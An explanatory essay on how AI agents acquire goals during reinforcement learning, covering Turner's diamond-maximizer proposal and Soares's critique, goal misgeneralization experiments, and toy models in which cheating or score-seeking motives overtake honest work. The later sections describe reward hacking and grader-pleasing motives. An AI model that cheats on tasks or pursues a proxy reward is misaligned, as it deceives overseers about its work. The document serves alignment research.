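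Turner thinks not, because the robot uses its motives to decide which plans to consider. It can foresee that the bacteria plan would produce no diamonds, so it has no reason to pursue it. Turner compares this to someone who values time with friends. Such a person doesn't search for the scenario that would most strongly trigger the feeling of friendship, since that would probably lead to daydreaming instead of seeing anyone.

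A commenter asked what distinguishes a harmless search from a dangerous one. Thinking hard about what to do also involves considering many plans and choosing the most appealing, and with enough thought that plan may be one that exploits a flaw. Turner was confident that the two are different but had no general rule for which plans an agent would avoid. The reply also assumes that the robot has a better way to tell that the bacteria aren't diamonds, and that this knowledge guides its choices. That assumption seems likely to hold when the flaw is a strange quirk about Tuesdays. It is less likely to hold if the robot's concept has included good fakes from the start, because the robot would not see a plan to make fakes as a mistake.

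### Harder tasks and reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the original diamond maximizer problem, published a critique later in October 2022. He argued that the robot never learns to think if the trainers only reward it for reaching diamonds, but that if they give it tasks that require thinking, they also reward drives that help with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Soares expected that by the time the robot was intelligent, the diamond motive would be one of many, alongside motives for glitter, for stones cut in a certain style, and for being close to diamonds.

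Turner answered that the story already includes hard tasks, each ending with a diamond, and that it doesn't matter if the robot also comes to value understanding the world. Turner asked why Soares expected the robot to acquire proxy motives *instead of* the diamond motive, rather than in addition to it. Turner considered proxies one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but expected fairly simple changes to the training to fix this.

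Turner suggested that such training might produce an intelligent agent, citing research in which simple statistical formulas outperform human experts. A common explanation is that experts know what to look at but weigh it poorly. Similarly, RL might enable the robot to surpass the people it imitated just by making better use of the routines it learned from them, although Turner admitted that this would take a lot of data.

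A related argument is that training corrects weak abilities more reliably than unintended goals. A robot that plans badly will fail at chess, mazes and mining, so reward keeps pushing it to plan better. But if training leaves a robot valuing carbon atoms in general, only rewards that distinguish diamond from graphite can push it to value diamond specifically.

Soares's other main objection is that a strong diamond motive may not stay strong once the robot starts to reflect on its motives and resolve conflicts between them. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet someone can drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, a person might decide to care about distant strangers as much as about someone in the same room, or to care about both as little as they care about people in the abstract. The strongest feeling isn't always the one that lasts, either.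 Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may, after reflection, keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

Turner argues that an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would not choose to become an agent that makes fewer. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the robot resolves conflicts between its motives through what Turner calls a values handshake. Suppose the robot could either look at some diamonds beside it or take a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it fetches the 100 first, it can still look at the others afterwards, so a consistent policy satisfies both motives better. The robot therefore changes itself to follow such a policy, and its preferences become stable.

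Turner distinguished the conflict between kindness and enjoyment of mocking others from the one in Soares's example. In Soares's example, diamonds and staples compete for materials and energy, but the agent can divide these resources, perhaps using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Enjoyment of mocking others directly opposes kindness, which is both stronger in most situations and easier for the person to endorse. Turner thought such direct opposition was one way that reflection removes a motive.

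Other commenters suggested that the settlement might not reflect how strongly each motive affects everyday behaviour. A person who feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it may not value eating it for its own sake, and may plan around the urge. The motives most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a drive for power, could influence the settlement most because they drive the reflection. In Turner's own story, the robot has a power-seeking motive that is active in most situations. The diamond motive would have to be just as involved in the robot's planning, which Turner's argument assumes but does not establish.

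One proposed solution was to treat reflection as another training situation. The trainers could have the robot think about its own motives and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But they would be rewarding a stated conclusion, which a robot could learn to give for several different reasons.

Commenters also argued about the analogy with evolution. One noted that most people in rich countries still have children, even though evolution gave them separate drives, such as a desire for sex and a wish to protect their children, instead of a single drive to have descendants. Another replied that fertility tends to fall with education and income, as people use new technology to satisfy other desires, and that a population whose fertility stays below replacement level eventually disappears. In the short run, the example fits Turner's modest aim better than Soares's pessimism, but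 it also shows that drives that once reliably led to children can stop doing so when circumstances change.

The dispute was partly about what would count as success. Soares saw the diamond problem as a test of whether anyone knows how to aim a mind at one exact target. He thought researchers would learn little about that from an agent with some concern for diamonds. Turner had never claimed to solve that problem and thought it was a poor choice of subproblem.

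### Does early training leave a lasting mark?

Much of Turner's case depends on the diamond motive forming first and lasting. This requires path dependence, meaning that what a network learns early affects what it learns later, even if later training contains the same information.

According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, early interventions can have large effects if path dependence is high, and a feature that the network learns early can remove the need for another that would do the same job. For example, a robot that already finds every reward using its concept of diamond would have little use for a concept of what labellers accept. If path dependence is low, the paper explains, researchers can ignore the order of training and ask which solutions the learning algorithm favours overall. Early interventions then have less effect on which concepts the network eventually uses.

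One commenter on Turner's proposal suspected that path dependence weakens as networks grow. When a very large number of weights contribute to a decision, each needs to change only slightly to alter it. The effects of such small changes roughly add up, so the order in which they happen matters little. The commenter also suggested that very large networks may generalize well because they approximate Bayesian learning, in which a learner considers many hypotheses and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. Such a learner would strengthen every motive that fits the rewards, without favouring the one that formed first.

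The commenter was unsure about this. Developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore some of the lost path dependence. A successful motive might also take over parts of the network that weaker motives were using, which would help it grow even faster. But a single update strengthens every signal that would have helped produce the rewarded action, so it isn't obvious why a network would build only on its existing diamond motive.

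How a network learns depends on the scale of its starting weights as well as its size. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, describe this scale as crucial. Small starting weights generally go with feature learning, in which a network develops new features during training, and push it towards simple solutions. A large network therefore doesn't have to stay in the region where effects just add up. But the paper studies small networks trained from scratch, while Turner's robot begins RL with weights that pretraining has already shaped.

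The objection also combines dependence on the order of rewards with dependence on the model that RL started from. The result could depend on the starting model even if the order made no difference. When changes simply add up, the neural tangent kernel stays roughly fixed, so the concepts from pretraining keep determining how the effect of each reward spreads. That would preserve the link between pretraining and the eventual goal but undermine Turner's plan to establish the diamond motive before introducing harder tasks.

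The commenter found the overall claim too good to be true, since it would mean that real training falls short of ideal Bayesian learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that this is no reason to think the claim is false, and that RL doesn't automatically find whatever earns the most reward. A robot can learn from a mistaken reward only if its own behaviour triggers one.

The policy gradient formula supports this reply, because a robot that has already learned to ignore fakes gets only a weak push from the occasional reward for approaching one. The trainers could therefore start with objects they can label perfectly and introduce difficult ones later. But weak pushes can add up over long training, and a robot that explores widely will find more of the trainers' mistakes.

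*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* cites some evidence that early training is predictable. In experiments with image classifiers, different networks learned to classify the same examples in a similar order, and more powerful networks began with the examples that weaker ones had learned. Small models might therefore show which motives form first in larger ones. This isn't evidence of path dependence, since the networks might have ended up in the same place even if they had learned in a different order. Measuring how long early goals last requires experiments that change the order, and the next section describes some of these.

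### Will the concept stay the same?

Prediction training continues throughout Turner's story, so a newer concept might replace the robot's original concept of diamond. Turner thinks the original has "job security", because decisions based on it keep earning reward.

If a robot earns 1 for approaching a diamond and nothing for staying away, the policy gradient formula gives a push toward approaching of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the robot approaches half the time. When it approaches 98% of the time, the push is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. A concept that forms only then could therefore receive less than a tenth as much reinforcement as it would have when the robot approached half the time.

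This protection fails exactly when the old concept doesn't lead to reward. If the trainers reward a new kind of fake, a concept that covers both diamonds and fakes leads to reward that the diamond concept misses. So how secure the diamond concept is depends partly on how consistently the trainers make mistakes. Turner's proposal to reward harder and more varied tasks can also create situations where the old concept is less useful than a newer one.

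A commenter thought job security might not work at all, and that the robot's own wish to keep its concept could be the only thing preventing increasingly alien concepts from replacing it. Turner agreed this was possible. If so, the robot's goal would be unprotected until the robot could understand and control its own training.

Another critic worried that if many natural concepts lie close to the intended one, training can gradually move a motive from one to the next. The critic contrasted heroin addiction, which creates a powerful new desire, with the way people's political views shift as the culture around them changes, in small steps that may cause no inner conflict. A few mislabelled zirconias, or a bias in which diamonds the trainers choose to show, could shift the robot's motive in the second way.

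Turner replied that slightly imperfect rewards need not ruin a motive, and that the trainers only have to score the situations the robot actually encounters, not every situation it could imagine. The robot also doesn't need an exact definition of diamond. Its diamond signal varies in strength and is strongest for typical diamonds, so it will seek those most. Small shifts at the edges of the concept are therefore fairly harmless, as long as typical diamonds stay at its centre. This argument is less reassuring for a concept such as human benefit, where people disagree about the typical cases too.

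If trainers stop rewarding the robot early, it may therefore still be pursuing glitter or some other accidental feature of the first training rooms, but if they continue for a long time, its motives may come to fit every mistake in the reward. Steven Byrnes named both dangers in the title of his 2025 essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In the earlier example with compound growth and a head start for the diamond rule, the trainers would have to stop before about 21 units of training to keep that rule ahead, even if the robot could not yet solve a maze.

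## What do agents learn to pursue when the intended concept is missing or hard to use?

In Turner's story, the robot has a concept of diamond before it earns any reward. In most experiments on how agents acquire goals, the network starts with random weights and has to learn what a coin or a piece of cheese looks like from the same rewards that train its behavior. Other experiments start with pretrained networks that contain both the intended feature and an easier one, and measure how much evidence it takes before the network uses the intended one.

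### Coins, corners and colours

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it.

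These agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave the end of a level a high value whether or not a coin was there. When the agent could walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This is a problem for Steven Byrnes's plan to tie a critic's estimates to a chosen concept, because the actor can pursue something other than what its critic values.

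The same researchers trained agents in mazes with the cheese always in one corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner still relied on location, unless the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys before opening the last chests, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory.

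A fourth experiment seemed to show that agents rely more on colour than on shape. Agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this result with more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes in a simpler maze. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow objects show up in both red and green. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the levels they trained on.

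Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent learned to find the yellow line mainly through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel sees a green line exactly as it saw its original target, while one that relies on the red channel can't see a green line at all. This explains much of the behaviour but not all of it, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

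They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three channels. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Training a single agent can therefore give a misleading picture of the goals a training method tends to produce.

Many of these agents learned something closer to "bright in the green channel", which reflects how computers store images, than to "yellow" or "line", the concepts a person would use to describe the task. An agent without suitable concepts can base its goal on whatever is easy to detect in its input, so people may not think to include that proxy in their contrast cases.

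### Training on two goals in turn

Turner's proposal depends on what happens when an agent that already has one goal starts earning reward for another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that navigated 8 × 8 mazes from images. Each goal was an object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

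Twelve agents trained for 3 million steps, one for each combination of colour and shape. Copies of each then trained for another 3 million steps on one of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents and brought the main analysis to 108. Brown and Young later added 190 agents whose mazes sometimes contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had shapes or a colour that no goal had ever had. Reward had only ever come from one object at a time, so the agents could have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and assumed that

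probability of choosing A over B = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of pairs. So most of an agent's choices fit a single ranking of objects, including objects it had never seen.

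Shape influenced these rankings more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. In the yellow-line experiment, agents appeared to prefer colour over shape, although both studies used the same general kind of image-processing network. Which feature is easiest for an agent seems to depend on details such as image size, colours and background, so neither result supports a general rule about colour and shape.

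Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses learned to value crosses, but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamond shapes. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more than before, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". For example, a rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

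The learning curves suggest why this happens. Agents' rewards usually dropped when their goal changed, then recovered quickly. Some agents' rewards didn't drop at all, because the agents already pursued a feature of the new goal. Since these agents were already succeeding, they had little left to learn from reward.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers for each agent, one for each colour and shape in the tests. These numbers determine a value *v* for every object, and the agent goes to an object presented alone with probability σ(*v*). The model simulates policy gradient training on these numbers, which is why Brown and Young call the method latent policy gradients.

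Each stage of the simulation increases the probability *p* of reaching the goal, plus a bonus τ × *h*(*p*), where *h* measures how uncertain the choice is. The bonus stops *p* from reaching 1, because real agents don't always succeed. Without distractors, the gradient is proportional to

(1 − τ*v*) × σ(*v*) × (1 − σ(*v*)),

which is zero when *v* = 1/τ. Training therefore raises the goal's value to 1/τ and stops. In a simplified version, where each feature *i* has a fixed strength *s*ᵢ, the features of the goal share the increase like this:

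increase in value of feature *i* = (1/τ − *v*) × *s*ᵢ² / (sum of *s*² over the goal's features),

where *v* is the goal's value before the stage begins. A stronger feature gets more of the increase, and its share depends on the square of its strength, as in the earlier two-feature example.

The formula reproduces both persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally strong and start at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 4. Training on a red cross raises red and the cross shape to 2 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 2, so the red cross is only 2 short of 4, and red and the cross shape gain only 1 each.

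| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent in the second row keeps the full value of its old goal because nothing in its later training reduces that value. The agents in the last two rows trained on the same goals in opposite orders, and each ended up preferring the shape it learned first.

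The full model also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, since Brown and Young had observed such effects. They fitted its 57 parameters once for all 298 agents. The squared strengths were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. If we ignore these interactions, training on a black cross would therefore give about 85% of the increase in value to the shape.

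The model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the agent's latest goal scored 77% on the first measure, so the earlier goal mattered. But a version given both goals without their order scored 87%. The order could make a large difference when two goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the variation overall. This gives some support to the commenter on Turner's proposal who doubted that the order of training matters much, though the commenter was talking about far larger networks.

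Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, which is a limitation given how much the random seed mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. They also tested only one network design, one type of maze and at most two goals in a row.

The main limitation is that the first stage only stands in for pretraining, because it is also RL. The agent learns both to detect red things and to pursue them, whereas a network trained on prediction could learn to detect red things without learning to approach them. In the model, blocking comes from the value a feature already has, so a feature that the network represents but that has no value yet would block nothing. Pretraining might instead change the strengths of the features, which the model holds fixed. If pretraining strengthened the diamond feature, that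 feature would get a larger share of the robot's first rewards, and it would start to block shininess only after gaining value from them.

### When a network has both features

Something like blocking can also happen within a single stage of training. Brown and Young relate their results to gradient starvation, which Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. If an easy feature and a hard one both predict the right answer, the network learns to use the easy one first. Its errors then shrink, which shrinks the updates that would have taught it to use the hard one. A diamond robot could stop learning from bright diamonds while still approaching them mostly because they are shiny.

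Studies of language models show how this affects features that pretraining has already supplied. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example from BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT would accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could identify who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Relying on word overlap usually worked in the fine-tuning data, where 90% of the pairs with such overlap were implications.

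Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a model will use. The first is extractability, which is how easily a classifier can learn to detect each feature. The second is the evidence against the shortcut, which is the share of training examples where the shortcut feature appears without the intended one.

They measured extractability in bits. A classifier trains on a small block of labelled examples and predicts the labels of the next block, then trains on both blocks and predicts a third, and so on. The measure is the total number of bits needed to correct its predictions. This total is low for a feature that the classifier learns quickly, so extractability is close to availability.

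In an artificial test, small networks classified lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the list contained a 2, which took about 400 bits to learn. When the intended feature was whether the list contained a 1, which took about 300 bits, the network learned to ignore the shortcut even if only 0.1% of the examples counted against it. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about 400,000 bits, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of examples counted against the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in pretrained language models on 20 sets of grammar problems.

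Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with RL in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. In the tasks whose intended features were easiest to extract, the model responded correctly to prompts that contained only the shortcut, even when it had seen none in training. In the three harder tasks, such prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model responded to them correctly.

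Models trained with evidence against the shortcut didn't always learn the intended feature. On most tasks, the model still did badly when the intended feature appeared alone, a case that never occurred in training. In the hardest task, with a lot of evidence against the shortcut, it learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Similarly, a robot penalized for approaching chandeliers could learn to avoid them without learning to approach a dull diamond. Cruz and colleagues used small models and discarded runs that failed on the simplest prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to current models.

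### Having a feature and preferring it

More pretraining can make a network prefer a feature it already has. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning Which Features Matter*, 2020) pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that paired a linguistic feature with a superficial one. For example, every positive training sentence might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". In the test sentences, the two features no longer appeared together.

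Most of the models could learn either a linguistic or a superficial feature when it was the only clue, although two of the four linguistic features needed around 100 million words of pretraining. But when the two clues always agreed, every model that Warstadt and colleagues had pretrained themselves mostly used the superficial one. Only the public model tended to use the linguistic one, and it still often used the superficial one.

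The models also differed in how many examples they needed to switch to the linguistic feature. The researchers replaced a few training sentences with ones that separated the clues. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, the public model needed only 10 such sentences out of 10,000.

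A probe could have found most of these features in models that later didn't rely on them, so finding a concept of diamond in a pretrained robot wouldn't show that RL will use it. The results are more encouraging about scale, since current models train on vastly more text than RoBERTa did. But grammar is a favourable case, because it is constantly useful for predicting text, much more so than the presence of "the". It is less clear that learning to predict text would make honesty more prominent than sounding honest, because both help to predict what people write.

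*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats reusing old features and learning new ones as separate problems. One set of experiments varies the share of a fine-tuning task's features that were already part of pretraining, from none to half to all. Another set uses tasks that need only new features. The distinction matters because training settings that work well for reusing features may not work well for learning new ones.

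### Concepts that form during reinforcement learning

An agent that starts without the right concept may still learn it from reward, as AlphaZero did in chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to track what the network represented during training. The probes came to detect many human chess concepts, a lot of them at about the same early point, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly.

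AlphaZero also developed concepts that people did not have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes work by Kim and colleagues on teaching AlphaZero's concepts to another system. It also reports features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions illustrating some of these concepts, and all four then did better on positions of that kind.

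Reward can lead an agent to form a missing concept, but only if the agent does worse without it. Chess makes this easier than most tasks do. The reward for winning matches the intended goal exactly, and a player that only tries to capture pieces will lose to an opponent that sets traps. Self-play keeps producing such opponents as both sides improve. In the original CoinRun training, by contrast, no level required the agent to notice the coin.

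An agent may also learn the intended concept after it has learned a proxy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that agents in a simple grid learn in stages, with long periods of steady behaviour separated by rapid changes. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens inside the network during these stages. The agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and in a random place in the other 60%.

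At first, the mouse ignored the image and moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned a proxy goal, which was to go to the top-left corner by a shortest route, passing through the cheese if it could. This also worked with randomly placed cheese if the mouse started below and to the right of the cheese, so the strategy failed in only about 42% of levels. Finally, the mouse usually learned the intended goal and went straight to the cheese from anywhere.

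The corner-seeking stage probably helped build the concept that replaced it. The layers that process the image became important only in this stage, because the mouse had to see where the cheese was to choose between equally short routes to the corner. When cheese-seeking first appeared, the network seemed to use a simpler method on levels that the corner strategy already solved than on the rest. This difference faded with further training, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

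Elliott and colleagues also identified a small group of starting positions that seemed to help the mouse learn to seek the cheese instead of the corner. In these positions, the cheese was next to the corner and the mouse started along the wall leading to the corner, so a mouse heading for the corner would miss the cheese by one square. When the researchers removed these positions from training, 67 of 100 runs reached the cheese-seeking stage, compared with 96 of 105 under ordinary training and 89 of 100 when they removed other positions instead. Near misses may help because a small change in behaviour is enough to earn a reward, which gives training an easy first step away from the proxy.

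Brown and Young's agents kept their old goals, while most of these mice replaced theirs. This may be because only the mice lost reward by keeping the old goal. An agent that would still pursue blue diamonds lost nothing while it trained on red crosses, since its mazes contained no blue diamonds, but a mouse that went to the corner missed the cheese in many levels. If that is the reason, a diamond robot that starts out pursuing shiny things will learn to pursue diamonds only if its training regularly includes situations where pursuing shiny things earns less reward.

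### Finding the situations in which a proxy fails

Trainers can't always think of such situations in advance, so it would help if the training method could find them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing levels by the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent actually gets:

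regret = best achievable reward − agent's reward.

Ordinary RL maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If the best reward in every level is 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 levels, an agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 even if it gets nothing in the other ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if training only guarantees an average within ε of the best, and the proxy fails in no more than a fraction ε of levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can satisfy the guarantee. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will, because it doesn't model which goals are easiest for networks to learn.

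Minimax regret training instead uses an adversary that chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on those levels. For the corner-seeking agent, the adversary would choose the ten levels with the cheese elsewhere. If training gets within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary, the agent is also within ε of the best reward on any other mix of the same levels, including one in which the proxy always fails.

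The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. In the corner and chest games, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when the proxy failed in at least about 10% of levels, while about 1% was enough in the dish game. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game, and some succeeded below that.

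One method could only replay levels that had already come up by chance, so it struggled when useful levels were extremely rare. Another method also made small edits to existing levels. In a further test, this method could prevent the agent from learning the proxy goal even when no level in the original training set exposed that goal, as long as the edits could create one that did.

These methods also need a good estimate of the best achievable reward. The adversary used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level. This worked poorly in the chest game, where levels with few chests were hard to solve by chance, so the estimate was too low to show how badly the agent was doing in them. The more flexible method then did worse than ordinary training. When it used the true best reward instead, agents learned the intended goal in all three games, even when the levels that exposed the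 proxy were very rare.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels it finds. If a robot trained to seek diamonds ignores dull uncut stones, an adversary could find levels that contain them and give the robot more practice. But if the trainers mistake cubic zirconia for diamond, a robot that approaches zirconia earns full reward and has no measured regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing those levels. It could even choose levels in which the robot correctly refuses a good fake, because the mistaken reward would count that as a failure.

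## How much do the odds at the start of reinforcement learning decide the result?

A language model might write a correct program to help the user, to pass the tests, or to please whoever grades the work. Most of the agents in the previous section had to learn a goal from scratch, but a pretrained model already has the beginnings of several. If Marks and colleagues are right that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, it also gives the model many possible reasons for doing the same thing. A motive's starting odds are the chance that the model acts on it when RL begins.

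Geodesic uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for everything relevant to alignment that a model has acquired from pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning. The group hopes that a model with good odds at this checkpoint will keep them through RL. Its toy model shows how that could happen and how it could fail.

### How reward changes the odds

The toy model treats motives as options that a model picks at random. Each motive *i* has a score θᵢ, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

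pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + …).

If acting from motive *i* earns an average reward of rᵢ, the model as a whole earns R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … on average. RL changes each score in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise R. Increasing θᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers the probability of every other motive *j* at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives pᵢrᵢ − pᵢR, so

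change in θᵢ ∝ pᵢ × (rᵢ − R).

This is the usual policy gradient formula, with motives in place of actions. When two motives earn the same reward, the bracketed term is the same for both, so the more likely motive gets a larger update. That makes it even more likely, and its lead grows for as long as the model can improve.

Suppose a model tries to help the user in 10% of its attempts, tries only to score well in 5%, and fails at the task in the other 85%. Helping and score-seeking both earn a reward of 1, and failing earns nothing. If training follows the formula in very small steps, by the time failures fall to 50%, the model is helping in 38% of attempts and score-seeking in 12%. When failures fall to 1%, the figures are about 95% and 4%. Helping started twice as likely as score-seeking and ended more than 21 times as likely, although both earned the same reward.

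If the starting odds had been reversed, reward would have risen along the same curve, but the finished model would have been score-seeking about 95% of the time. Geodesic simulated a case like this, in which an aligned and a misaligned motive produced the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new situation. Three runs differed only in the starting odds of the two motives. The runs were indistinguishable during training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in the new situation.

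### When cheating pays better

Geodesic also imagines a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can get full marks on all of them by cheating. The table applies the formula at two points in training.

| | Honest work | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Odds early in training | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Change in score | +0.070 | +0.018 | −0.088 |
| Odds later in training | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
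| Change in score | −0.006 | +0.006 | 0 |

Early on, the average reward is only 0.10, so honest work and cheating both earn far more than average. Honest work is five times as likely as cheating and is reinforced almost four times as strongly. Later, the average rises to 0.806, slightly more than the 0.8 that honest work earns, so every further update favours cheating. Once failures have disappeared, the average must lie between 0.8 and the 1.0 that cheating earns, so cheating becomes more likely however rare it is.

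Honest work therefore needs a bigger head start as the model improves. When the average reward is near zero, honest work gains on cheating if it is more than 1.25 times as likely. At an average of 0.7, it has to be more than three times as likely, and from 0.8 upwards no head start is enough.

In this example, good starting odds delay the point at which cheating overtakes honest work, but never prevent it. One unit is the amount of training that would change the scores by the amounts in the table if the odds stayed fixed. From the early odds, honest work passes 80% after about 14 units and peaks at almost 98%, and cheating overtakes it after about 370. If cheating starts at 0.2% instead of 2%, it takes about 70,000 units to overtake honest work, almost two hundred times as long. Training that stops before then leaves a mostly honest model.

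Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved general versions of both results. Their Proposition 2.1 concerns a model that mixes several fixed policies (ways of responding to prompts). Its weights on these policies come from a softmax, and training follows the average update in infinitely small steps. If the policies don't all earn the same reward, then:

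- **Concentration.** The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero.
- **Amplification.** If two policies both earn the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps increasing.

Amplification can be proved by tracking v = exp(−θ) for each policy, which is smaller for more likely policies. If two policies have equal rewards, their values of v change at the same rate, so the difference between them is a constant, c. The ratio of the larger weight to the smaller is 1 + c/v, where v is the value for the more likely policy. This ratio keeps growing because v keeps shrinking.

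This amplification depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under the natural gradient, a variant that corrects for the shape of the softmax, each score grows in proportion to its reward. This is the compound growth that Wentworth expected in the debate over Turner's proposal. Two equally rewarded motives then keep their original ratio, so helping would stay twice as likely as score-seeking. A head start also counts for much less against a better-rewarded rival. From the early odds in the table, honest work would peak at about 59%, instead of almost 98%, before cheating overtook it. A real network has no separate score for each motive, so it isn't clear which version is closer to what happens in practice.

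### Luck in the early samples

Real training estimates the average update from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the model from the table makes eight attempts before its first update. All eight fail 36% of the time, and the model doesn't change. There is also a 7% chance that at least one attempt is cheating and none is honest. The first update then strengthens only cheating, even though honest work was five times as likely.

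Geodesic simulated this kind of training many times from the same starting odds. When two equally rewarded motives began with equal odds, training with small batches and large steps led to one motive dominating in some runs and the other dominating in others. Larger batches and smaller steps made the outcomes vary less. In the cheating example, some starting odds that led to honest work under the average update still led to cheating in a fraction of the sampled runs, because cheating happened to turn up early. A developer who trained one model and found it honest would not know how often the same training would produce a model that cheats.

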